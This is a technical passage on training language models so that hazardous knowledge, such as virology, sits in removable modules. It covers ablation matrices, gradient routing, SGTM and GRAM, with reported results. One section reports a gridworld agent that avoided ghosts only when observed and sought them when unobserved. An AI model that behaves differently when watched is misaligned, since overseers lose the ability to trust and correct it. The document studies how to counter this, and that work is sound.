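### Building the matrix for a trained model

A software tool can read function calls straight from source code. For a network, every cell has to come from a measurement.

The developer first sets aside test text for each domain. This should include general text and the closest neighbours of each hazard, such as immunology for virology. It records the complete model's loss on each set, ablates one module by setting its outputs to zero, and records the losses again. Each cell of the matrix holds the difference:

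Δ(m, d) = L(d, without m) − L(d, complete model)

Here m is the ablated module, d is the domain of the test text and L is the loss. The rows are modules and the columns are domains, which reverses the direction of a DSM. The virology module's row now shows everything that depends on it, so the developer wants that row to be empty outside virology. The developer doesn't need to multiply this matrix by itself, because an ablation already includes the indirect effects.

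Deleting almost any set of weights does some damage, so a good experiment needs a control. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, studied four domains (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code) in three ordinarily trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each domain, they silenced the 2% of neurons most selective for it, measured the damage, and subtracted the damage caused by silencing the same number of neurons chosen at random.

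The result is close to what a developer would hope for. When the silenced neurons and the test text belonged to the same domain, the average loss rose by 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) When they belonged to different domains, the average change was between −0.06 and +0.01 nats. In the largest model, silencing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on English by 0.013 nats and the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which means that the probability the model typically gave to the correct token in Chinese text fell by a factor of more than 5,000.

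In a matrix for removable modules, a large off-diagonal entry means another domain relies on the ablated module. If deleting virology damages immunology, the core may have come to depend on the virology module, or the labellers may have mistakenly assigned immunology text to it. Checking which documents had the largest drop in performance should help distinguish these causes. A negative entry means the other domain improves slightly without the module, so the module was interfering with it.

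A small entry on the diagonal is also a problem. It means that either the module learned little or the core holds a second copy of the same knowledge, and in both cases deleting the module won't remove the capability. A large entry is necessary for removal but not sufficient, because the remaining weights may still make the capability quick to relearn.

The matrix also can't show damage to a domain that has no column. Armstrong and colleagues found this when they added a test of 150 school-level mathematics problems, written in English. Silencing the code neurons had hardly affected the loss on English text, but it cut accuracy on the mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random neurons did. In the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 37.3% to 5.3%. A developer who removed code from that model and checked only the four original columns would not have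 noticed that it could no longer solve most of the mathematics problems it had solved before.

The test was small, and silencing random neurons changed the scores by five to eight points. Silencing the code neurons had a much larger effect in all three models. Other effects were less consistent. Silencing the English or Chinese neurons lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 10 points or more but made little difference to the other two.

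### Why ordinary training leaves few removable blocks

Languages and code are the easy case. Armstrong and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on four groups of academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They measured each neuron's activity in every group and calculated what share of the total came from the group where it was most active. A neuron equally active in all four would score 25%.

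Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons scored above 60% for languages and code, but none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models did for academic subjects. Silencing a subject's most selective neurons cut accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points on average and on the other subjects by 3 to 8. This shows some specialisation, but removing biomedicine this way would also reduce accuracy on history and physics.

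A simple linear classifier could still identify a question's subject from a model's internal signals more than 85% of the time. This shows that the signals contain information about the subject. It doesn't show that the subject has its own removable part, because many shared weights may produce those signals together.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training text. Chinese and English use different tokens, so their gradient updates change largely different weights, whereas biology and physics papers share their grammar and much of their vocabulary. This explanation is plausible and fits the update rule, but the team didn't test it by training models on different text. The two comparisons also use different measures, loss on passages for one and accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the other. Even so, the finding gives reason to doubt that a model will contain a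 ready-made virology block, because virology and general biology are much closer to each other than biomedicine is to history.

Another way to look for blocks is to examine the weights themselves. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, sort the neurons on either side of a layer into clusters and define clusterability as

C = (sum of W² within clusters) / (sum of W² over all weights)

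where W is the weight of one connection. A layer made of completely separate blocks would score 1. With k clusters, random weights score about 1/k.

An ordinarily trained image classifier scored only about 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 for random weights, so roughly 40% of the squared connection strength crossed the boundary even though an algorithm had searched for a good one. A small language model, Pythia-70m, gave similar results. Filan, Casper and colleagues had reported a slightly more encouraging result in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which found that trained networks are often more clusterable than untrained ones. The two findings are compatible, since a network can be more clusterable than chance and still be far too entangled to take apart.

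Both teams also showed that training can change this while reducing accuracy only slightly in the small networks they tried. Golechha and colleagues added a term to the loss function that rewards clusterability. A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly with its components split into fully separate clusters. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. About 30% of test samples needed all four clusters for a correct prediction after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 1% after fine-tuning with the extra term.

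A reward for clusterability keeps the blocks apart, but they may not be blocks that a developer would want to remove. In the image classifier, the clusters specialised without anyone choosing their subjects. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. Another, which mainly recognised ships, also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. The developer still needs a way to decide which knowledge goes into which block.

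Many current models already contain what look like modules. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each MoE layer holds many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If one expert specialised in biology, a developer could delete it.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for such specialisation in six MoE models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the output on text from a given domain, and took the top 6.25% as that domain's set. Sets from two samples of the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74%, while sets for different domains overlapped by only 15 to 24%, which shows that neurons do specialise by domain.

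Each domain's neurons were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts served other domains too. Only 28 to 40% of the neurons in a typical set were exclusive to it. That figure slightly understates the separation between subjects, because the team treated multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same subject as different groups. Still, deleting a whole expert would damage several subjects and leave some of the target subject's neurons in other experts.

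The router's behaviour is a poor guide to what depends on an expert. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics engineers use to choose which experts to delete, including how often the router selects an expert and how strongly the expert responds. At 200 token positions per test, they ablated the active expert that a statistic ranked highest, then the one it ranked lowest, and compared the damage. Across three models and 60 combinations of statistic and layer, no statistic reliably identified the expert that mattered more. The entries in a dependency matrix therefore have to come from ablations rather than records of which parts are active.

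### What one matrix can miss

Dependence in a network is a matter of degree, unlike in software, where a file either calls another or doesn't. Ablating a module will change the loss on every domain at least slightly. Milev and colleagues note that a DSM can record the strength of each dependency as a number instead of a mark. The developer then has to decide how small a number must be to count as no dependency. One sensible threshold would be the difference in loss between two models trained identically except for their random initialization. Averages can also hide concentrated harm. An average rise of 0.01 nats on immunology text might reflect a negligible change throughout, or a rise of one nat on 1% of the text.

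Dependencies also shift during training. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). During pretraining, rankings at neighbouring checkpoints typically had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.94, so neurons kept changing roles even while the ranking of whole experts looked fairly stable. During post-training, the correlation was above 0.99. A matrix from halfway through pretraining may therefore be out of date by the end. One from the end of pretraining is probably a better guide to the finished model, but the developer should still measure again, because a stable ranking of neurons doesn't rule out new dependencies on a removable module.

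The hardest dependencies to find are those that appear only when several parts are removed together. Engmann and colleagues removed experts cumulatively from OLMoE, a model that activates eight experts per token in each layer. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. Someone who ablated these experts one at a time might wrongly conclude that nothing depended on any of them, because the rest of the network could compensate. In the last layer, removing just two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

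Removable modules could hide a dependency in the same way. Suppose, as another invented example, that the virology module and a chemistry module have both learned a laboratory technique that general biology relies on. Ablating either one raises the loss on biology by 0.01, because the other still supplies the technique. Ablating both raises it by 0.50. The developer can detect this by comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

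Δ(A and B, d) − Δ(A, d) − Δ(B, d)

The result here is 0.48, and a value that far above zero means that the two modules were covering for each other.

These tests require only running the model on test text, with no further training, so a developer with four modules can check every combination. Sixteen modules have too many combinations to check, but a developer could still test every module alone, all 120 pairs, and each capability profile it plans to deploy.

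## Confining one domain by controlling which weights learn from it

A dependency matrix can show how well separated a module is, but training has to produce the separation. Gradient routing does this by confining what the model learns about one domain to weights reserved for that domain. Alex Cloud and four colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*, and a team that included Cloud later developed a stricter version.

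### Expand, route, ablate

To find out how each weight affects the loss, training software works backwards through the network from the output, a procedure called backpropagation. At each step it combines the gradients of later values into the gradient of an earlier one. Gradient routing adds an adjustable factor, α, to this calculation:

R(v) = Σ α(v, u) · R(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here R(v) is the routed gradient of the loss with respect to a value v inside the network, and the sum covers every value u that the network computes directly from v. The developer can set α separately for each connection and each training example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 blocks the example's gradient through that connection, and a negative value reverses it, so the weights that receive the reversed gradient learn to predict the example worse.

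The factors affect only the backward calculation. When the model makes a prediction, it uses all its weights, including those that the example can't change. The extra multiplications take very little time compared with the rest of training.

The team's method for removing a capability has three steps. "Expand" adds new hidden units, with random starting weights, to some of the layers. "Route" trains the whole model from scratch, but reduces or reverses learning from forget data in those layers' original units. "Ablate" deletes the new units. A very short round of fine-tuning on retain data then repairs some of the damage.

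### Stories without trees

The main test used a 28-million-parameter model and 400,000 simple children's stories written by another language model. The forget data consisted of every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals, about a fifth of the total. The team added 64 hidden units to each of the first five layers and set the routing strength for each token. "Tree" appeared only in forget stories, so it received full-strength routing, with an α of −0.75 for the original hidden units. "Bird", which was about four times as common in forget stories as elsewhere, received weaker routing, and "the" received none.

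To imitate imperfect labelling, the team treated some tree stories as harmless, then compared routing with data filtering, which discarded only the labelled tree stories. Whenever labels were missing, routing raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports increases of about 0.5 for routing and 0.3 for filtering when half the tree stories were labelled, and 0.25 and 0.15 when a quarter were. Routing kept its advantage after fine-tuning on 64 tree stories. But with complete labels, filtering was the hardest to reverse, and routing was only about as robust as RMU, the post-hoc unlearning method, once the team corrected for its damage to the model overall.

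That damage was substantial, and the loss on stories without trees rose in proportion to the amount of text routed. Given an opening about a girl named Lily, one model wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing word is presumably "tree". The model had learned sentences that need the word and then lost the word, whereas a model that had never read about trees would have put the toy somewhere else.

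Deleting the extra units from a model trained without routing made almost no difference, so the deletion alone did not cause these effects. The results depended heavily on what the team routed, where, and how strongly. When the team routed to attention heads, for example, the deletion did too much harm to the model's other abilities.

### Working from very few labels

The experiment with 20 virology tokens, described earlier, comes from *Gradient Routing*. It used a 700-million-parameter model and reserved 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. The team then repaired the model by training it for 32 steps on general text, about four million tokens, and for up to 20 steps on only two virology texts. After this repair, the overall increase in loss was much larger on virology text than on general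 text. With such unequal retraining, general text was bound to recover further, so the final gap probably overstates how cleanly the units had captured virology.

A smaller demonstration gives better evidence that a few labels can have a wide effect. The team routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that pass between the layers of a 303-million-parameter model. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although training had not treated these tokens specially. Adding a constant to the number made the model write about California. The list also included "Japan", "Mexico" and "almonds" further down, which suggests that a module built from sparse labels may also collect harmless neighbouring knowledge.

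The third experiment concerned behaviour rather than knowledge. A small agent moved around a five-by-five grid until it reached a diamond or a ghost. The team wanted it to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts. In most episodes the trainers couldn't see which one it had reached, and the agent's input showed when they couldn't. An agent penalised for reaching ghosts while observed learned to avoid them when observed and walk to them otherwise.

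With gradient routing, the agent earned the same reward for reaching either square. Observed diamonds updated one part of the network, observed ghosts updated another, and the team switched off the ghost part after training. At an observation rate of 5%, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods at six times that rate.

*Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight*, an online post that reproduces the experiment, found a simpler way to get most of this benefit. The ordinary agent performed well early in training but then got worse as it learned to exploit the unobserved episodes. Its trainers could set aside some observed episodes as a test and keep the version of the agent that did best on them. This mostly matched gradient routing, though it fell slightly short when the trainers observed only 1% of episodes. The gridworld is therefore weak evidence that gradient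 routing is necessary. The experiment also differs from capability removal, because removing the agent's ghost part takes away its tendency to head for ghosts but leaves its ability to find its way around the grid.

### Masking updates to the weights

Shilov and colleagues published the stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in December 2025. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 hidden units in every layer for the forget data. In their larger model that was 64 out of 4,096 hidden units, or about 1.6%. These reserved weights form the removable module and the others form the core. Each of the three classes of training text then gets its own treatment, with uncertain text left unlabelled:

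| Training text | Making the prediction | Computing the update | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | The whole model takes part | The software sets the core's gradients to zero | Module |
| Unlabelled | The whole model takes part | Ordinary training | Module and core |
| Labelled as retain data | The software sets the module's weights to zero | Ordinary training | Core |

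On labelled forget data, the model uses both the core and the module, but training updates only the module. On labelled retain data, the core runs without the module, which makes the core less likely to depend on it. After training, the developer removes the capability by permanently setting the module's weights to zero.

The most important change from the original method is the point at which the mask applies. The MLP part of a layer computes

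h = f(W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

where x is the incoming signal, h holds the hidden units, y is the output, f is a fixed function, and the W's and b's are weights. The original method masks the gradient at h. On forget data, this stops the core's share of W₁ from learning. But the gradient for W₂ is

∂L/∂W₂ = (∂L/∂y) · hᵀ

which depends on the gradient at y and the value of h, and neither of these passes through the mask. Forget data therefore goes on changing the core's share of W₂. The original method also left some layers unmasked altogether, so forget data could change those too.

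Masking at h also distorts the gradients in earlier layers, including those of weights that are supposed to learn, because backpropagation has to pass through the hidden units to reach those layers. SGTM computes all the gradients as usual, then sets the core's gradients from labelled forget data to zero in every layer, so the module's weights still receive their correct gradients.

In a test on Wikipedia text, the original method finished training with roughly the same losses that a model trained on filtered data reached a fifth of the way through. Shilov and colleagues also tried letting forget data update the core's output weights, such as W₂. This lowered the loss on other subjects but gave a worse balance between removing and retaining knowledge than filtering did.

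### Why missed text tends to update the module

Labellers will always miss some forget data, and SGTM trains both the module and the core on the documents they leave unlabelled. Absorption limits the damage because most of what the model learns from those documents still ends up in the module. *Gradient Routing* suggests that labelled text first builds features in the module that are useful across the domain. Those features would then help predict unlabelled text from the same domain, leaving less error for the core to learn from.

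The core learns less from a token when the module already helps predict it. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. Suppose the core alone would give the correct token in a virology paper a probability of 0.01, and the module raises it to 0.90. The gradient shrinks from −0.99 to −0.10, so training on the paper pushes the core towards that token only about a tenth as hard.

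This works only if the module is active while the model trains on unlabelled forget data. In an earlier design called DEMix, separate experts handle forget and retain data, and only one is active at a time. Unlabelled forget data goes to the retain expert, which then learns the unwanted knowledge. In the tree-story experiment, deleting DEMix's forget expert had no effect unless the labels were complete.

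SGTM has a similar weak point. If a classifier confidently labels a virology paper as retain data, the software switches the module off and the core learns from the whole paper. Shilov and colleagues tested artificial labelling errors, but they always put the missed text in the unlabelled class, so their tests don't cover this mistake. A developer should therefore keep the retain class small, as the team did, and check it carefully.

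To look for absorption directly, the team took an SGTM model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. They gave it new text in both languages, with no masks, and measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights in the module and in the core. This relative gradient was mostly larger in the module for Spanish text and in the core for English text.

The evidence for the core is less clear. Spanish text produced gradients there almost as large as English text did, which is hard to reconcile with other tests showing that the core learned little Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. The model had also trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows that a specialised module attracts further learning from the same kind of text, but not how early in training this begins.

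### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The bilingual experiments used children's stories in English and their machine translations into Spanish, about 1.2 billion tokens in total. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model and varied how much of the Spanish was left unlabelled. When 1% was unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as thoroughly as a perfect filter would have. It also weakened the model's English, which ended at about the level that a model trained with 99% of the Spanish filtered out had reached after 80% of its training.

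They also measured leakage, the amount that the core learns from forget data the labellers missed. First they trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, which showed how the loss on Spanish falls as the model sees more of it. They then compared an SGTM model, after deleting its module, with that curve:

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM training)

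When the labellers missed 20% of the Spanish, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as the labellers missed no more than 40% of the Spanish. Leakage also fell consistently as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging because other research suggests that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, which would make imperfect filters more dangerous at larger scale. But the trend comes from only four model sizes, all tiny, so it is weak evidence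 about much larger models.

The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign unreasonably low probabilities to certain words, which raises the loss even if much of the underlying knowledge remains. For their main results, the researchers corrected for this by training one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary. They left this correction out of the leakage measurements to keep the comparison simple, so the model may retain more Spanish than those measurements indicate.

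### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second main experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, as the forget data. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so the labeling errors occurred naturally.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained more on the remaining subjects.

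A difference in loss is hard to interpret, because the same improvement takes far more computing power for a good model than for a poor one. The team therefore trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted the curve

loss = a · C^(−b)

where C is the computing power used in training and a and b are constants. This let them convert each loss into a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training run needed to do equally well. The results below are for the finished models, after the deletion of the SGTM module.

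| Subject of the test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| Culture, geography and history | 110% | 115% | 95% |

A good method has a low score for biology and high scores for the other subjects. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, with only a small loss of general knowledge. The paper measures that loss as a compute penalty (100% minus the compute ratio) and reports it as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models score above 100% on general knowledge because they trained on more general-knowledge text.

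Damage to neighbouring knowledge is a bigger concern. SGTM preserved much more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter, but much less than the weak one. Some damage is unavoidable, since even the weak filter lost 7%, presumably because biology helps a model learn medicine. Shilov and colleagues point out that SGTM has a higher biology loss than either filter at any given level of loss on neighbouring subjects. That is a fair way to compare the methods, but a developer with a fixed budget would end up with a model noticeably worse at medicine than a weakly filtered one.

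The results don't seem specific to biology. When the team repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare as the forget data, SGTM again gave a better balance than either filter, but again ended with a higher loss on everything else.

In the relearning test, the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 fine-tuning steps to match an ordinary model's biology loss. The weakly filtered model took 325 and the RMU model only 50. SGTM therefore removed biology about as deeply as strict filtering, which left out biology and three other subject areas, while keeping more knowledge of those three.

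### Whether the model is simply weaker

SGTM models have a somewhat higher loss on general text. A model that is worse at everything would also do badly on biology and might take longer to retrain, so the researchers had to rule out general weakness as the explanation for their results.

A repeat of the relearning test used copies of the filtered models from before the end of training, at step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. These unfinished models were slightly worse at general knowledge than the finished SGTM model. SGTM took about as many steps to relearn as the weakly filtered model, and it resisted relearning better than the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore can't explain SGTM's resistance. The comparison gives little reason to think SGTM beats filtering on this test, but even matching filtering is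 far better than what post-hoc unlearning achieves.

Less favourably, the SGTM model recovered faster than the weakly filtered one at the start of fine-tuning, though the two later converged. The researchers infer that the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

They also checked whether a few very bad predictions were driving up the average loss, and found that losses had instead risen moderately across a wide range of biology tokens. This doesn't show how well the model would do on an actual task. The models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, so they used loss as a proxy for capability throughout.

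### The model with its module switched on

The standard version of SGTM would give the public a suitable model, but it does poorly for a vetted laboratory, which would use the model before deletion. With the module switched on, the model's compute ratio on biology was only 15%, meaning that an ordinary model would have been equally good at biology after 15% of its training. The module was probably too small for the subject, and the core could not learn from the labelled biology articles, which might have helped.

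Shilov and colleagues then tried a looser version with 256 reserved hidden units per layer, which let biology text update the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) and the output weights of each MLP. The compute ratio on biology rose to 70% with the module on, with almost no loss on other subjects. After deletion it was 12%, compared with 5% for the weak filter. The looser version is much better for a developer with two kinds of customer, but the removal is less complete, and the team published relearning results only for the standard version.

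### Routing or filtering

The case for filtering is strongest when the labels are good. In the bilingual experiments, Shilov and colleagues simulated classifiers of widely varying quality. Filtering matched SGTM's removal of Spanish only when the classifier caught every Spanish story, but across most of the range it left the model with better English than SGTM did. In a comment on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Sanderson argues that leading developers will choose mainly on performance, and that filtering probably performs better as labelling approaches 100%. Another advantage is that filtering takes little computation, which O'Brien and colleagues report as less than 1% extra for their models. Rathi and Radford add that filtering can work despite noisy labels if the developer spends enough on pretraining, and that a filtered model can still learn to handle questions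 about the missing subject appropriately.

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the core learned as much from SGTM as it would have from 965,000 Spanish tokens in ordinary training. To match that, a filter could let through only 965,000 of the 718 million Spanish tokens, so it would have to catch about 99.87% of them. That level of reliability is easy to reach when separating Spanish from English, but much harder when separating hazardous virology from ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist came close, at 98%, but only by flagging more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

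*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* also argues that a capable model will learn dangerous information from whatever the filter misses, because that information helps it predict other text. A model with a module gains less from storing the same information in the core, if the module is large enough to hold it. The commenter "the gears to ascension" doubted this, expecting that gradients passing back through the module would cause earlier layers of the core to learn the same material. The commenter gave about a 63% chance that the rest of the network would still learn substantially more of the unwanted behaviour than it would with filtering.

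SGTM prevents the core from learning from labelled text in this way, since the core's gradients are zero in every layer. The core can still learn from unlabelled text, but the leakage measurements include anything it learns this way, and the total leakage in the bilingual model was small. The objection could still hold for much larger models, which learn more from each example.

Even perfect filtering can leave a capability behind if the model can acquire it from other data. *Gradient Routing* demonstrates this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. After training only on handwritten digits from 5 to 9, the network still produced codes with enough information to reconstruct the digits 0 to 4 about as accurately. Gradient routing doesn't solve this entanglement by itself. It separated the two groups only with an added penalty that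 encouraged sparse codes, and a similar penalty without routing achieved much of the same effect.

The objection that real labelling errors aren't random applies here too. The Wikipedia experiment partly answers it, because its labels came from a real classifier. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* studies systematic blind spots directly, in reinforcement learning (training by reward) with models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it attaches modules to already pretrained models. It is still unknown whether, during pretraining, a module would absorb an entire category of virology papers that the labelling missed.

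The proxies may also have made the task easier. Biology was almost 4% of the Wikipedia text, and Spanish was more than half of the bilingual text. Truly hazardous material is probably much rarer, so a module would have less labelled text to specialise on. However, Roland and colleagues found that routing removed capabilities better than filtering when labels were sparse, and they used larger models and several domains.

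Filtering is the better choice for a developer who needs only one restricted model and can label the hazardous text almost perfectly. Routing makes more sense when the labels are likely to miss a noticeable share of that text, or when some customers need the capability. Serving those customers, though, requires a version of routing that works well with the module switched on.

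## Confining several domains in a single training run

Shilov and colleagues confined one domain at a time, and their standard model predicted biology text poorly even with the module switched on. This is not enough for a developer with several hazardous domains and several kinds of customers. In July 2026 Roland and colleagues described Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method that confines several domains in one training run and is intended to keep each fully useful to the customers who need it.

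### A core and several small modules

GRAM leaves the attention part of each transformer layer alone and widens the MLP part. The usual MLP belongs to the core. Beside it, each layer gets one small extra MLP per domain, and together a domain's small MLPs form its removable module. All the MLPs in a layer read the same signal x, and the layer adds up their outputs:

h(x) = core(x) + m₁ · aux₁(x) + m₂ · aux₂(x) + …

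Here aux₁ is the first domain's MLP module, and m₁ is its switch, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. To remove virology, the developer sets the virology switch to 0 in every layer or deletes the virology module's weights.

In the team's 800-million-parameter model, the core has 6,400 hidden units per layer and each module has 640, which comes to 49 million weights per module. GRAM's modules take up a much larger share of each layer than SGTM's did, which may partly explain why they work better when they are on.

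Training software processes text in batches. With GRAM, each labelled batch comes from a single domain, and the label determines which weights take part and which ones learn:

| Batch | Active during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, sometimes with one module picked at random | Core |
| Text labelled with one domain | Core and that domain's module | The module every time, the core only some of the time |
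| Unlabelled text | Core and every module | Core and every module |

Unlabelled hazardous text can still reach the core, so the design depends on absorption to steer most of that text's effect into the right module.

### Reading a compute ratio

Like Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues report nearly all their results as compute ratios. To calculate one, they measure an ordinary model's loss on a domain about 100 times during its training, then fit a curve

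L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants for that domain. Turning the curve around gives the number of steps an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A / ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is then

compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model)

As an invented example, suppose A is 10, α is 0.1, s₀ is 0 and the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps. Its final loss is 3.71. A model with a loss of 3.98 matches the ordinary model at step 10,000, so its compute ratio is 0.5. The second half of training lowers the loss by only 0.27 because progress slows so much towards the end of a run.

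A ratio of 0.5 after removal should be compared with the score of a model trained on filtered data, which is rarely close to zero. A model that never saw any virology can still predict much of a virology paper from its knowledge of English, scientific writing and general biology, so that ratio does not by itself show that removal failed. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models did score close to zero on biology, but biology made up a far larger share of that study's training text. Each hazardous domain was only about 0.25% of the training text for the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, so an ordinary model trained on that text had less specialised knowledge to lose.

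### Three settings

The developer has three settings to choose. The team varied two of them in a small model trained on children's stories.

Auxiliary spread is the probability that the core learns from a batch of labelled domain text. Raising it from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. At a setting of 1, the ratio on removed topics rose further to 0.97 after a relearning test, so almost none of the removal lasted. Developers who want a better model with the module on therefore have to accept that turning it off removes less.

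In GRAM, the core is frozen for every virology batch only when the spread is 0. Anthropic's explanation simplifies this by describing the core as frozen whenever the model trains on virology. The 800-million-parameter model used a spread of 0.5, so its core learned from about half of the virology batches. Rather surprisingly, the removal still worked nearly as well as filtering the data. This is probably for the same reason that absorption occurs, since the virology module was active for all those batches.

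Core robustness is the probability that a random module is switched on for a batch of general text. Switching modules on this way trains the core to work alongside them. When the team set it to 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but 0.87 with a module on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 0.93 either way. At 1, the core never trained on general text without a module, and its score without modules fell to 0.79 because it had come to use them, in Parnas's sense. Higher settings also lowered the score on retained topics, from 1.05 to 0.92, which the team attributes to weaker specialisation in the modules.

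The third setting, the auxiliary factor, controls how much emphasis training puts on each removable domain. Raising it improves the model's performance when that domain's module is on. With a fixed training budget, this presumably leaves less training for other text.

The recommended ranges are 0.3 to 0.5 for spread and 0.2 to 0.5 for robustness. They come mostly from a 26-million-parameter model, so a developer of a much larger model would probably have to search for suitable values again.

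### Five profiles from children's stories

The first experiment used about two million short stories written by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. The team took the first four topics in alphabetical order as removable domains and put the other 44 in the core's training data. They trained one GRAM model with 26 million parameters and compared five capability profiles, one with all modules off and four with a single module on. For each profile, they also trained a separate model from scratch on filtered data.

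The table gives the compute ratio for each removable topic. "Off" means the profile with no removable topics, and "on" means the profile that keeps only that topic.

| Topic | GRAM, off | Filtering, off | GRAM, on | Filtering, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Aliens | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

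GRAM closely matched filtering with one training run instead of five. For bygone eras, however, switching the module on raised the score only from 0.90 to 0.93, so there was hardly any separate capability to remove. This is presumably because a model learns most of what it needs to write about the past from the other 44 topics.

Switching on one topic also had little effect on the topics that were off. Deadlines, for example, stayed between 0.61 and 0.62 whichever other module was on.

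The change is easy to see in the models' continuations of a story in which a character named Samuel wakes up to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, GRAM continued with "a small alien, glowing and strange". With all the modules off, it had Samuel look out at "tiny robots working in the fields". The filtered model, which was trained without alien stories, also produced a robot. These results are better than that of the earlier tree-story model, which left a gap in the sentence where "tree" belonged.

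The team then tried to restore the removed topics by fine-tuning each model for 75 steps on 128 passages per topic. The average on removed topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 for MaxEnt, the post-hoc unlearning method.

A developer might want far more than four modules, so the team repeated the experiment with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 removable topics, keeping their combined share of the training text at 20%. The score on general stories stayed at about 0.88 and the score on retained topics at about 0.9. Removal became slightly weaker as the number of topics grew, with scores ranging from 0.65 to 0.74 before relearning and from 0.71 to 0.84 after it. The team attributes this to each module having less text to train on. These results suggest that adding modules does little harm, but the topics of children's stories are much easier to label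 than 20 overlapping fields of science.

### Four dual-use domains

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. The four removable domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Roland and colleagues again tested five profiles and compared GRAM with four other methods.

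Filtering needed five full training runs. MaxEnt started from one ordinary model and unlearned the unwanted domains separately for each profile. The other two methods start with a model trained only on general text and add the domains afterwards. In full fine-tuning, the developer makes a copy of that model for each domain and trains all its weights on a mixture of general and domain text. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the model and learns a compact correction to some of its weight matrices:

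W′ = W + BA

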